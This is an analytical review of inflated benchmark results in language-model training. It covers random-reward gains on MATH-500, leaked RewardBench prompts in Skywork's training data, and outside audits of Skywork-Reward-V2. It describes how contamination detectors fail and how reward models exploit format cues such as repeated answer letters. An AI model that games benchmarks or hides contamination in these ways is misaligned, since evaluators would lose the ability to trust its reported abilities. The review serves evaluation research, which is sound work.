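In reinforcement learning for mathematics, a simple program usually does the reward model's job, giving 1 to answers that match the official solution and 0 to the rest. In a 2025 study, Rulin Shao and colleagues replaced this program with a coin toss. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition problems. Correct rewards produced a gain of 29.1 points, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards.

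In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was recalling answers it had seen before. They reproduced its gains with random rewards and with rewards for matching a popular wrong answer, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained little or got worse. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems from after Qwen2.5's release, the rate was 0% for both models.

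The proposed mechanism by which random rewards could help a model recall answers is clipping, a rule that limits how much one training step can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6 before the rule takes effect. For a token at 0.85, the cap would be 1.02, but probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the rule never limits its increase. Random rewards would then tend to strengthen whatever the model already favors, including memorized answers.

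To test this explanation, the researchers generated new arithmetic problems, which they called RandomCalculation. Each one combines whole numbers up to 100, or their fractions, squares and cubes, in a chain of operations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, separately for problems with 5 and 10 steps. The answers often have many decimals, so exact matches are rare, and the correct reward gave partial credit. For a model answer a and a true answer b,

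$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the true answer is 200 and the model gives 200.4, the reward is 1 − 0.2 − 0.001, or about 0.80.

Only correct rewards steadily improved the model, which eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on 5-step problems, but these faded on 10-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers and penalizing right ones quickly ruined performance.

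The starting score on MATH-500 is also a problem. The 2026 version of *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 72.2% when it received the problems as plain text, but 21.6 points less (50.6%) in the official chat format, which this model had not learned to use. The gain from random rewards was 21.4 points. If Shao's model also started from 50.6%, random rewards brought it to 72.0%, about where it would have been with a better prompt. Correct rewards would have brought it to 79.7%, so the real gain from them was perhaps 7 or 8 points. Unlike the misleading gains in school testing, this one comes from a first score that was too low.

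### The reply in "Mirage or Method?"

RandomCalculation matches MATH-500 much less closely than GSM1k matches GSM8K. Long decimal arithmetic and competition problems take different skills, so random rewards might have failed because of the task and not because the questions were new. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a similar argument in *Mirage or Method?*, proposing that random rewards work when a model is already good at a task, whether or not it has seen the test.

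They measured this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model gets 4 of 16 samples right, its average accuracy is 25%, but the chance that 4 samples drawn from those 16 include at least one correct answer is 1 − 495/1820, or 73%. A high pass@k suggests that the model can already solve a problem and mainly needs to do so more consistently.

The most useful evidence comes from Operation, a group of questions in the logic benchmark KOR-Bench. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B could complete any truncated Operation question word for word, so there was no sign of contamination. Both models still had high pass@k scores.

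| Model and test | Before training | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 53.6 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Cipher | 4.8 | 3.6 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, random rewards produced 55% of the gain from correct rewards on MATH-500 and 48% on Operation. If the gain from random rewards required contamination, the Operation figure should have been close to zero. Llama also improved on Operation, though it got worse on MATH-500.

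Part of these gains probably comes from formatting. Rewarding Qwen2.5-7B only for formatting its answers correctly added 14.5 points on MATH-500, nearly as much as random rewards did, and 10.0 points on Operation. Formatting does not explain the other 16 points gained on Operation.

Some results in *Mirage or Method?* don't fit the theory, however. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 1.5% to 10.2% on SynLogic, a puzzle set that the paper classifies as a poor match for the model. On BBH, which it also classifies as a poor match, the model started at 45.2%, well above its score on Operation, and random rewards lowered its score by 12.5 points. Pass@k may be a better guide than average accuracy, but it doesn't cleanly separate the successes from the failures.

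### What later experiments found

Later work supports parts of both explanations. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that a contaminated Qwen model trained on random or wrong rewards became better at predicting the answers to problems but worse at predicting the problems themselves, as one would expect from recall. But Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reported gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too, and calculated that clipping is too weak to provide a useful learning signal. They also cite a study by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement.

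The strongest evidence that random rewards can raise scores without contamination comes from Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They tested OLMo-2, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training, on newly generated arithmetic word problems. One checkpoint from late in training started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points across eight runs with random rewards. In another experiment, they replaced the training questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a math problem. The best of 32 runs still went from 20.5% to 68.5%, although there were no questions whose answers the model could have remembered. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%.

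Qwen2.5 had very probably seen MATH-500, but a gain from random rewards doesn't prove that a model has seen a test. It also doesn't show that the model has learned new mathematics, because random rewards contain no information about which answers are right. Whether such a gain counts as inflation depends on what the score is used for. The model does give more correct answers to the same prompt, but the higher score would mislead someone who wants to know whether the training method teaches mathematics.

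*Checking the Checkers* still describes the cause as an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Luck also affects the results enough that a researcher who tried one checkpoint once could easily have concluded either that random rewards work or that they don't. Mao and colleagues started eight runs from their most responsive checkpoint and found an average gain of 26.8 points, but most of it came from four runs that ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across 12 checkpoints from the same stage of training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that 26.8-point gain, and it exceeded 10 points at only three.

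## RewardBench and the leaked prompts in a Skywork training set

In October 2024, two reward models from the Chinese company Skywork AI ranked first and seventh on the RewardBench leaderboard. Nathan Lambert, RewardBench's lead author, reported in a note titled *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)* that their training data shared hundreds of prompts with the benchmark. Skywork then removed most of the overlapping data and retrained both models. We can estimate how much the leak inflated the scores by comparing the original and retrained models, a comparison that is rarely possible.

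### How the prompts got there

RewardBench took most of its prompts from existing public datasets. Meta probably trained Llama 3.1 405B on some of the same text. That model then wrote the prompts for the Magpie Ultra dataset. The Magpie method gives a chat model only the marker that opens the user's turn. The model fills in a question of the kind it saw in training and then answers it. If it has memorized a benchmark prompt, it may write out that prompt as if it were new. Skywork's training set of about 80,000 pairs included 27,785 from Magpie Ultra (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024, *Skywork-Reward*).

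Lambert called the contamination unintentional and would never have expected it in a Magpie dataset. Meta's role is inferred, and some prompts may have leaked another way. For example, LLMBar, one of RewardBench's sources, took some of its prompts from Alpaca, a popular training set. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* casts more suspicion on Skywork. It says the company's intention is hard to determine but argues that Skywork clearly knew how to choose training data that leads to high scores on a popular benchmark.

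Skywork's selection method supports Lambert's view of the copied prompts. The company chose Magpie pairs by topic and by their scores from the reward model ArmoRM, and neither step used RewardBench's prompts. But it kept the top 30% of pairs in mathematics and in coding, and only 10% of the rest. RewardBench tests both subjects heavily, so this may have been reallocation toward tested subjects, which is a separate issue from the leak.

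### Searching for shared runs of words

Lambert's script extracts every run of 7 to 13 consecutive words from the opening user message of each training pair, does the same for each RewardBench prompt, and scores each match by the number of runs the two share. One shared run is enough to flag a training prompt. A longer shared passage only raises the score, because it contains more runs. A shared passage of 59 words, for example, contains 53 runs of seven words, 52 of eight, and so on down to 47 of thirteen, for a score of 350.

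The three matches that Lambert printed score 2,128, 350 and 294, exactly what unbroken passages of 313, 59 and 51 words would score. These are clearly copies, including one prompt for the model to act as a novelist. A match with a score of 1 shares only seven words, which could be a stock phrase.

The table combines Lambert's counts with the size of each part of the benchmark, as given by Lambert and colleagues.

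| Part of RewardBench | Pairs | Matches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 447 | 233 | 52% |
| Code, in six programming languages | 984 | 297 | 30% |
| Chat | 358 | 37 | 10% |
| Harder chat | 456 | 41 | 9% |
| Safety | 740 | 65 | 9% |
| Total | 2,985 | 673 | 23% |

The shares are upper limits because the script searches Skywork's sources one at a time and counts a benchmark prompt twice if it matches text in two of them. The 297 code matches also represent far fewer distinct problems, because RewardBench includes the same problems in six programming languages, with 44 to 53 matches in each language.

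Using the same script, Skywork found 5,402 matching prompts in its training data. It removed the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra but left the other sources alone, and 445 matching prompts remained. The cleaned version, v0.2, dropped 4,957 pairs, or 6% of the set, but the number of matching benchmark prompts fell only from 673 to 460. The dropped pairs had matched just 213 benchmark prompts, an average of at least 23 pairs per prompt. Llama seems unlikely to have written out each of these prompts 23 times, so many of the dropped pairs probably shared only a phrase with the benchmark, such as "what is the smallest positive integer such that".

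### Scores before and after the repair

Skywork retrained both models on the cleaned data with the same settings. If the leak had inflated their RewardBench scores, those scores should have fallen, while scores on tests with other prompts should have stayed about the same. The table adds results on RewardBench 2 from Malik and colleagues, and on JudgeBench's 154 knowledge questions from *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unpublished questions from real users.

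| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B, original data | 92.5 | 73.1 | 58.5 |
| Skywork 8B, cleaned data | 93.1 | 71.7 | 59.7 |
| Skywork 27B, original data | 93.8 | 75.8 | – |
| Skywork 27B, cleaned data | 94.3 | 75.3 | – |

RewardBench scores rose slightly after the cleaning. To estimate the inflation, we can take the original model's lead over the cleaned one on RewardBench and subtract its lead on RewardBench 2:

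$$\text{8B: } (92.5 - 93.1) - (73.1 - 71.7) = -2.0$$

$$\text{27B: } (93.8 - 94.3) - (75.8 - 75.3) = -1.0$$

Inflation would make these numbers positive. However, the standard error is about half a point for a RewardBench score and a little over a point for a RewardBench 2 score, so both results could be due to chance. The JudgeBench difference amounts to two questions. Inflation of 5 points would probably have shown up in this comparison, but inflation of 1 point might not have.

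Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the dropped pairs conflicted with RewardBench's preferences. This is plausible because the benchmark's prompts leaked but its answers did not. For each Magpie prompt, Llama generated five answers and ArmoRM scored them. The highest-scoring answer became "chosen" and the lowest "rejected". RewardBench's mathematics pairs, by contrast, set a reference solution against a flawed one. A model trained on the Magpie pair learns to prefer whichever of two other answers ArmoRM scored higher, even though both could be right or both wrong.

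The repair could also have lowered the scores only slightly. Mathematics and code each count for an eighth of the overall RewardBench score, and the other three parts count for a quarter each. With these weights, the matched prompts account for about 17 points out of 100. If the leak had raised accuracy on them from 90% to 100%, the overall score would have risen by 1.7 points. The repair removed about a third of the matches, so it would have lowered the score by only about half a point. Liu and colleagues also tried removing every matching pair and describe the results as virtually identical, but give no figures.

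The comparison has other weaknesses. Dropping 6% of the training data can change a model even if none of the dropped pairs contain leaked prompts, and Skywork used early stopping (ending training when results on a validation set stop improving) when it retrained. A third model, trained after dropping 4,957 Magpie pairs at random, would have helped separate these effects from the effect of the leak. Each version was also trained only once.

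More importantly, the comparison can't detect a leak in the language model that a reward model is built on. Skywork's 8B model started from Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from the same family as the one that generated the Magpie prompts. If Meta trained both language models on benchmark text, the original and cleaned reward models have the same advantage, and subtracting one score from the other cancels it.

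The leak also affected more than two models. Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. They used the cleaned set as the starting point for Skywork's next generation of reward models. The 8B model trained on the cleaned set was still one of the two most-downloaded dedicated reward models that *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* examined in July 2026.

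Other training sets also overlap with RewardBench. Skywork ran the script on Preference 700K, a popular set, and found 15,349 matching training prompts, nearly three times as many as in its own data. Yet the same two base models scored 86.9 and 88.1 on RewardBench when trained on Preference 700K, more than 5 points lower than when trained on Skywork's own data. The two sets differ in many ways, but the amount of overlap is a poor predictor of the score.

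### What a word search misses

A search for shared runs of words misses paraphrases. "Three pens cost two dollars, so what do twelve cost?" and "Find the price of a dozen pens if they sell at $2 for 3" are the same problem but share no run of seven words. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* points out that a language model can now produce such rewordings easily. It adds that shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question, or labeling them "a." instead of "A)", can also hide a match. Relabeling wouldn't hide a match from Lambert's script, which ignores punctuation and single letters, and shuffling would do so only if the question itself was short.

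The script can't match short prompts, even to exact copies. It skips one-character words, so "How can I kill a Python process?" has only five words left, too few for a match. This may partly explain why the script matched only 2 of the 404 prompts in XSTest, a set of mostly brief safety questions.

The script also produces false matches because it skips one-character words, including single digits. For example, "If 3 painters finish 4 rooms in 6 hours, how long do 2 painters need?" matches the same question with other single-digit numbers and a different answer. The script doesn't compare answers either, so it can't distinguish a training pair that contains RewardBench's solution from one that only shares the question.

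Most importantly, searching for leaked prompts requires access to the training data. Lambert added a flag to the leaderboard for models known to have used the leaked set, but this gives developers a reason to keep their data private. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* proposes also labeling every model by whether its training data is public.

### Testing the model instead of the data

If the data is private, researchers can look for signs of a leak in how the model behaves. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*. They deliberately trained Qwen2.5-7B on half of the questions from six reasoning benchmarks, with worked solutions from a stronger model. They then checked whether ten detection methods could distinguish those questions from the half the model had not seen.

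The leak raised the average score by 8.8 points. Given one seen and one unseen question, the best detector ranked the seen one as more suspicious 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reinforcement learning on clean questions reduced this to 80%, and several weaker detectors fell close to guessing as training continued. Most of the inflation remained after reinforcement learning, when the model trained with the leak averaged 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a model trained through the same stages without it.

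Many detectors check whether a model is unusually confident on the questions it has seen. Wang and colleagues traced these detectors' failure mainly to the clipping rule in reinforcement learning. One common detector lost 14 points with clipping and only 2 without it. Detection was even harder when they trained a finished reasoning model on leaked questions. The average score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, and no detector averaged above 63%. Training had also made the model more confident on similar questions it hadn't seen.

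These results don't affect word searches, which examine the data and not the model. They matter most for generative reward models, whose developers often train them to reason in the same way. A scalar reward model outputs only a number, so seeing what text it has memorized requires testing the language model it came from.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which are language models before any chat training, for leaked questions from 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted a leak only if the model then wrote out another test question in full, with its options and official answer, that was not in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in the coding benchmark HumanEval, 80% of GSM8K and 35% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science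 questions. One of its HumanEval recitations repeated a typo from the original. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9% of HumanEval and almost none of the other two.

This matters for RewardBench because its code pairs are adapted from HumanEval problems. A reward model built on a base model that has memorized the official solutions might recognize the correct program without evaluating whether it works. Unlike the Magpie leak, this one would include answers, and searching the reward model's own training pairs would not reveal it.

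The study also recalculated each model's score with every recited question marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, taking it from first place to last. The recalculated score is a lower limit on the model's true ability, because it could have solved many of those questions anyway. Comparing its accuracy on recited questions with its accuracy on the rest is more informative. On GSM8K, ERNIE got about 92% of the recited problems right and about 86% of the others. On GPQA it got 76% and 50%. The leak therefore seems to have mattered much more on GPQA, even though ERNIE recited less of it. But recited questions may be easier than the rest, and ERNIE may have seen questions that it didn't recite. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cautions that finding no recited questions doesn't establish that the training data was clean.

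### Why a clean search does not replace an audit test

Finding no leaked prompts in a training set would not rule out overfitting to RewardBench. After releasing its first models, Skywork filtered its training pairs further and added some that it had previously discarded. RewardBench scores rose to 96.8 for the 27B model and 95.5 for the 8B. Liu and colleagues did not release these versions, partly because they couldn't tell whether the scores reflected overfitting or better rewards. The 27B model's score is reason to suspect some overfitting, because RewardBench has faulty labels and a model with perfect judgment would probably score only about 95.

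Even if a search of this data found no shared prompts, the score could still be inflated, because developers can choose data or checkpoints to suit a benchmark without copying from it. An audit test would measure the inflation directly, whatever its cause and without access to the training data. One could give the old and new versions several hundred fresh pairs and see how much of the 3-point gain from 93.8 to 96.8 remained, but measuring such a small gain precisely would take thousands of pairs.

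## Outside checks on Skywork-Reward-V2

In July 2025, Skywork AI released its second generation of reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2. The best of them, which has only 8 billion parameters, outscored every other open reward model on seven benchmarks. It scored 96.0% on RM-Bench, where the best earlier scalar model in Skywork's comparison scored 75.4%. Skywork did not publish the training pairs, so outsiders couldn't search them for benchmark prompts as Lambert had done after the 2024 leak, and had to test the models instead.

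### Two Llama models with almost the same name

The developers, Liu and colleagues, collected about 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. First, fewer than 20 annotators checked a small part of the data, using search engines and language models. Language models then labeled similar pairs, with the human decisions as examples. The developers trained a reward model on the results, found pairs it got wrong, fetched similar pairs for labeling and repeated the cycle eight times. In a second stage, language models and the first-stage reward models filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human help, leaving 26 million.

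Seven of the eight released models use only these 26 million pairs. The eighth, which Skywork calls experimental, also uses pairs from the 14 million that the filter rejected, but with "chosen" and "rejected" swapped. The rationale is that if a label looks wrong, its opposite is probably right. Two of the models build on Llama 3.1 8B, the experimental one (the 40M version) and one without the swapped pairs (the 26M version). Their official names differ only in the ending "-40M".

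The figures in the table are Skywork's own. PPE has a Preference part, made up of human votes between chatbot answers, and a Correctness part, made up of questions with checkable answers. RMB covers 49 kinds of everyday request.

| Benchmark | INF-ORM 70B (2024) | V2 Qwen3 8B | V2 Llama 8B, 26M | V2 Llama 8B, 40M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.1 | 93.7 | 96.4 | 97.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 84.1 | 86.5 |
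| PPE Preference | 64.2 | 70.6 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| PPE Correctness | 64.4 | 75.1 | 83.4 | 87.2 |
| RMB | 70.5 | 81.2 | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| RM-Bench | 75.4 | 82.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| JudgeBench | 70.2 | 73.4 | 80.0 | 83.4 |
| Average | 73.8 | 79.3 | 85.8 | 88.6 |

On JudgeBench, the 40M version scores about the same as the reasoning model o3-mini-high. It trails 83.4 to 86.2 in Skywork's average, which weights four subjects equally, but leads 82 to 80.9 in the official average, which weights every question equally.

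### Removing an irrelevant instruction

Zhilin Wang, a researcher at NVIDIA, thought Skywork-Reward-V2's benchmark results sounded too good to be true. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Wang noted that scores on these benchmarks don't usually rise together. Skywork's own paper gives a correlation of only 0.03 between PPE Preference and RewardBench 2. Wang was most suspicious of the JudgeBench result, because that benchmark's questions call for reasoning and a scalar model writes out no reasoning.

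Wang's test used the 154 knowledge questions in JudgeBench, which are multiple-choice. Each prompt ends by telling the model to repeat the letter of its answer five times, as in "KKKKK". This probably helps software find the answer, but it doesn't affect which answer is right. Wang deleted the instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the answers, which still contained the chosen letter once. This turned the questions into style audit items, in the terms Koretz and Béguin used for school tests. The table converts Wang's percentages to numbers of questions.

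| Reward model | Correct, original | Correct, without the instruction | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 Llama 8B, 40M | 124 (80.5%) | 103 (66.9%) | 21 |
| V2 Llama 8B, 26M | 115 (74.7%) | 108 (70.1%) | 7 |
| V2 Qwen3 8B | 107 (69.5%) | 98 (63.6%) | 9 |
| Skywork 8B (2024), original data | 90 (58.5%) | 82 (53.0%) | 8 |
| Skywork 8B (2024), cleaned data | 92 (59.7%) | 83 (53.9%) | 9 |

The 40M version went from 9 questions ahead of the 26M version to 5 behind. Whether chance could explain this depends on how many questions changed in each direction, but Wang published only the net changes. Suppose first that no question went from wrong to right. Then the 40M version lost 21 questions and the 26M version lost 7. If each of these 28 losses was equally likely to fall on either version, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 80 tries.

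Now suppose that each version also gained 10 questions, so that the 40M version lost 31 and the 26M version lost 17. If the changes are independent, the 14-question difference between the net losses has a standard error of about 8, and chance would produce a difference that large about once in 12 tries. But with that much random change, the largest and smallest net losses among the other four models would typically differ by about 11 questions, and they differ by only 2. So the result is probably not due to chance, though one test of 154 questions isn't enough to be sure.

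The starting scores are also slightly uncertain. Skywork's paper reports 76.6% for the 26M version on the same questions, or 118 correct, which is three more than Wang measured. It reports 123 correct for the 40M version. By those scores, the 40M version led by 5 questions rather than 9.

All five models lost at least 7 questions, so part of the drop may have an innocent cause. Scalar models score from the end of an answer, where a repeated letter makes the final choice easy to read. The 40M version may rely on that cue more than the others. A useful control would use a different instruction that keeps the final choice equally visible, such as writing the letter in brackets.

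Wang called the test "certainly not a perfect design" and concluded only that the 40M version had possibly gained from fitting to benchmarks. Wang also pointed out that the drop shows overfitting to JudgeBench's template, not to MMLU-Pro, the source of the questions. A model that had memorized MMLU-Pro's answers could still get the questions right without the instruction. Wang has a competing interest, having helped develop Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, a reward model that both Llama versions beat on all seven benchmarks. But the models and questions are public, so anyone can repeat the test.

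In the same table, the 26M version beat the 2024 model with cleaned data by 23 questions in the original format and by 25 without the instruction, so it kept its full lead. The 40M version's lead over that model shrank from 32 questions to 20.

### What the developers say about contamination

Liu and colleagues say they used Lambert's script to remove every training pair that shared a run of 13 words with a prompt from any of the benchmarks. They later ran a stricter search for shared runs of 5 to 13 words in the answers as well as the prompts. A language model reviewed the new matches and classified all of them as common phrases. They also allowed no overlap in the human-checked data.

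If the first filter worked as described, it should have caught the instruction that Wang deleted, because that instruction contains a 15-word sentence. The 40M version would then not have been trained on that sentence. Its dependence on the format could still have come from reworded versions of the instruction, or from answers that end in a repeated letter. Without the data, outsiders can't check the filter or either of these possibilities.

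The revised paper, which the machine-learning conference ICLR lists for 2026 as *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, may not describe exactly the data used to train the released models. It includes OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B among the models that labeled pairs, but OpenAI released that model in August 2025, a month after the reward models came out, so at least some of the labeling it describes must have been done later.

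The choice of data and checkpoints is a separate concern. In the first stage, the developers picked checkpoints by accuracy on their own human-checked pairs, which is good practice. But they also plotted average benchmark scores throughout the project, and they advise other developers to watch those scores and stop adding data when the gains become small.

Wang's result agrees with a warning in the developers' paper about the swapped pairs, the only known difference in training data between the two Llama versions. The developers describe the benefit of these pairs as purely empirical and say they lacked the money to investigate it properly. They write that the pairs might contain noisy preferences or ones that current benchmarks don't cover. But they did have people check a sample of the swapped labels, and the people agreed with 92% of them.

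Wang also criticized the paper for not testing whether the reward models help train better language models. The developers added such tests to the revised paper.

### Last place in a competition of ten

Luo, Cao and colleagues (January 2026) ranked the 26M version last of ten reward models in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*. They did not test the 40M version.

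They took prompts from six public benchmarks and had a language model rewrite them into new and harder ones, to reduce the effect of any leak. For each of 1,000 prompts, they collected answers from five language models, and all ten reward models scored every answer. To make the rewards comparable, the researchers rescaled each model's to run from 0 for its lowest to 1 for its highest. For reward models A and B and a pair of answers, they then calculated

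$$\text{discrepancy} = \left|(A_1 - A_2) - (B_1 - B_2)\right|$$

where A₁ is A's rescaled reward for the first answer, and so on. If A gives the answers 0.8 and 0.3 while B gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the discrepancy is |0.5 − (−0.2)| = 0.7. For each of the 45 pairings of reward models, they kept the 10 answer pairs with the largest discrepancy, out of 10,000 possible pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 then decided which answer in each pair was better.

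The original version of Skywork's 27B model from 2024 came first, agreeing with Claude on 91.6% of its pairs. Skywork's original 8B model from 2024 was sixth at 44.1%. The 26M version of V2 agreed on 24.9%. Other V2 models also did poorly, with the Qwen3 8B model seventh at 37.6% and the Llama 3.2 3B model ninth at 26.0%.

An agreement of 24.9% doesn't mean that the 26M version is usually wrong. On most of the selected pairs, the two reward models prefer different answers, so only one of them can agree with the judge. The average agreement across the ten models is 49.9%, and it would stay near 50% even if all of them became much better. Each comparison also uses the most extreme 0.1% of answer pairs, so a model could be the most accurate of the ten on ordinary pairs and still disagree with the judge on most of the extreme ones.

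A single unusual answer can also change the rescaling. Suppose nearly all of a model's rewards lie between −10 and 10, but one terrible answer gets −60. Rescaling then divides by 70 instead of 20, and a gap of 7 between two answers shrinks from 0.35 to 0.10. The formula will mostly select pairs on which the opposing model has a very large gap, so the judge compares that model's strongest preferences with near-ties from the first model. Luo and colleagues found that the ranking stayed stable when they varied the number of pairs, the judge and the random sample, but they did not vary the rescaling.

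The AI judge seems to be a smaller problem. On 200 of the pairs, Claude agreed with the majority vote of three language researchers 94.5% of the time, and two other AI judges did almost as well. Training a reward model on 4,500 pairs that the judge labeled also improved the model's RewardBench 2 score. The reported gain is 3.1 points, but the reported scores for the benchmark's six parts imply a gain of only 1.2.

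A preference for detailed answers could explain much of the ranking. In one example, two answers both corrected the myth that lemmings jump off cliffs. A Skywork model scored the shorter one higher, while the judge preferred the more comprehensive one. RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer is longer or more formatted, produce nearly the opposite ranking. The 26M version gets 86.5% on them, the Qwen3 8B V2 model 70.1%, fifth-placed ArmoRM 55.8% and the cleaned-data version of the competition's winner 42.1%. Training on Skywork's newer data may have overcorrected for length. That would be a real flaw, since the three researchers mostly agreed with Claude, but it affects every V2 model and gives no particular reason to think that the 26M version's benchmark scores are inflated.

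### Comparing siblings on RMGAP

The V2 models allow a cleaner comparison because seven of them share their training pairs and differ mainly in their base language model. Leaked or favorably chosen training pairs should raise the scores of all seven. If one of the seven leads the others on public benchmarks but not on an audit test, the likely causes are its base model, how its developers tuned it, or a difference in what the tests measure. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses the same design to study how biases in reward models depend on the base model.

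Wang had already noticed that the Llama models scored much higher than the Qwen3 8B model, but mixed up the two Llama versions. Wang's gaps of 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 points on JudgeBench are between the Qwen model and the 40M version, which had more training data. With the 26M version, the gaps are 10.2 and 6.6 points, and the average gap over all seven benchmarks is 6.5 points.

In May 2026, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether these two siblings can match an answer to what a particular user wants. The benchmark has 1,097 items. For each item, language models wrote four answers to one question, varying in formality, length, technical level, objectivity and structure. They then wrote a new prompt for each answer that made it the best of the four. In an item about armed robbery, for example, a short, formal definition suits a prompt from someone preparing legal documents, and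 a long, casual explanation suits one from someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, for a total of 12 prompts per item.

| Reward model | Average of seven public benchmarks | RMGAP, pairs | RMGAP, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 Qwen3 8B | 79.3 | 70.0 | 49.2 |
| V2 Llama 8B, 26M | 85.8 | 68.0 | 46.6 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B (2024) | 69.9 | 67.3 | 45.3 |
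| Skywork 8B (2024), original data | 70.1 | 64.7 | 42.1 |

The 26M version scores 6.5 points higher than the Qwen version on the public benchmarks but 2.0 points lower on RMGAP, where it trails by 1.8 to 2.1 points in each of the four subject areas. Zhou and Li give no standard errors. If the two models' accuracy on a single item typically differs by 20 points in either direction, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the 2.0-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

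Both versions beat the older models, but the 26M version leads URM-LLaMa by only 0.7 points, compared with 15.9 on the public benchmarks.

Benchmark data leaking into the base model's training probably doesn't explain the Llama version's lead on public benchmarks. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, before RM-Bench and JudgeBench appeared, while Qwen3 came out in 2025, so Qwen3 is more likely to have been trained on those benchmarks' answer pairs. Llama 3.1 could still have been trained on the older questions that some of the pairs use.

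A more plausible explanation is that Liu and colleagues gave the 8B Llama model special attention. Llama has no advantage among the smaller models. Llama 3.2 3B averages 77.1 on the public benchmarks and Qwen3 4B averages 77.8. Going up to 8B adds 8.7 points for Llama but only 1.5 for Qwen, and on RM-Bench's hard pairs it adds 18.7 for Llama and 2.2 for Qwen. Liu and colleagues tracked the benchmark scores of an early version of the 8B Llama model as they trained it, so they may have chosen settings that suited it. However, a model they built on Google's Gemma 2 9B and trained on the same curated pairs averaged 82.8, so Llama isn't the only base model that does much better than Qwen3 8B.

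RMGAP also measures something narrower than the public benchmarks do. All four answers to a question are meant to be good, so getting better at spotting factual errors would have little effect on a model's score. Language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, and one of the two models that reviewed them was a Qwen model. If the review favored prompts that were clear to a Qwen model, it could have given the Qwen sibling a small advantage. For these reasons, we can't treat the 8.5-point difference between a lead of 6.5 and a deficit of 2.0 as a measurement of inflation.

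Another test of an ability the model wasn't trained for gave a worse result. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers that used stored information about them with answers that didn't. Despite its good results on seven benchmarks, the 26M version agreed with people on 52.9% of the 291 comparisons, no better than the 55.0% it would have got by always picking the answer without memories. When the model could see the stored information, it picked the answer that used that information in 81.1% of cases, while people did so in 45.0%.

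### Evidence that the models did improve

RewardBench 2, which uses mostly new prompts, was about a month old when Skywork released its models. Liu and colleagues could not have tuned their main data-quality experiments to it, because it did not exist when they ran them. The 26M version scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2 and the 40M version scored 86.5, while the best earlier scalar models scored 76.7. The 26M version still led the leaderboard in March 2026, according to *One Bias After Another*.

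The 26M version also kept its lead over its Qwen counterpart on RewardBench 2, where it was ahead by 5.9 points, compared with an average of 6.6 on the six older benchmarks. If tuning to the older benchmarks had produced most of that lead, the lead should have been much smaller on the new one. Almost half of the 5.9 points come from the questions on following precise instructions, where the 26M version scored 66.2 and the Qwen model 49.1.

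The pattern of scores on RM-Bench is encouraging too. In September 2026, *Patterning in Practice* still described the V2 models' resistance to style bias as state of the art. Its researchers also tried deliberately fitting to RM-Bench, by giving more weight to training pairs that they expected to help with the benchmark's hard pairs. Accuracy on the hard pairs rose by 14.2 points, but accuracy on the easy ones fell by 14.0. The 26M version scores well at all three levels, with 97.0% on easy pairs, 95.0% on normal ones and 86.5% on hard ones. A simple bias toward short answers could not raise all three scores, although a leak could.

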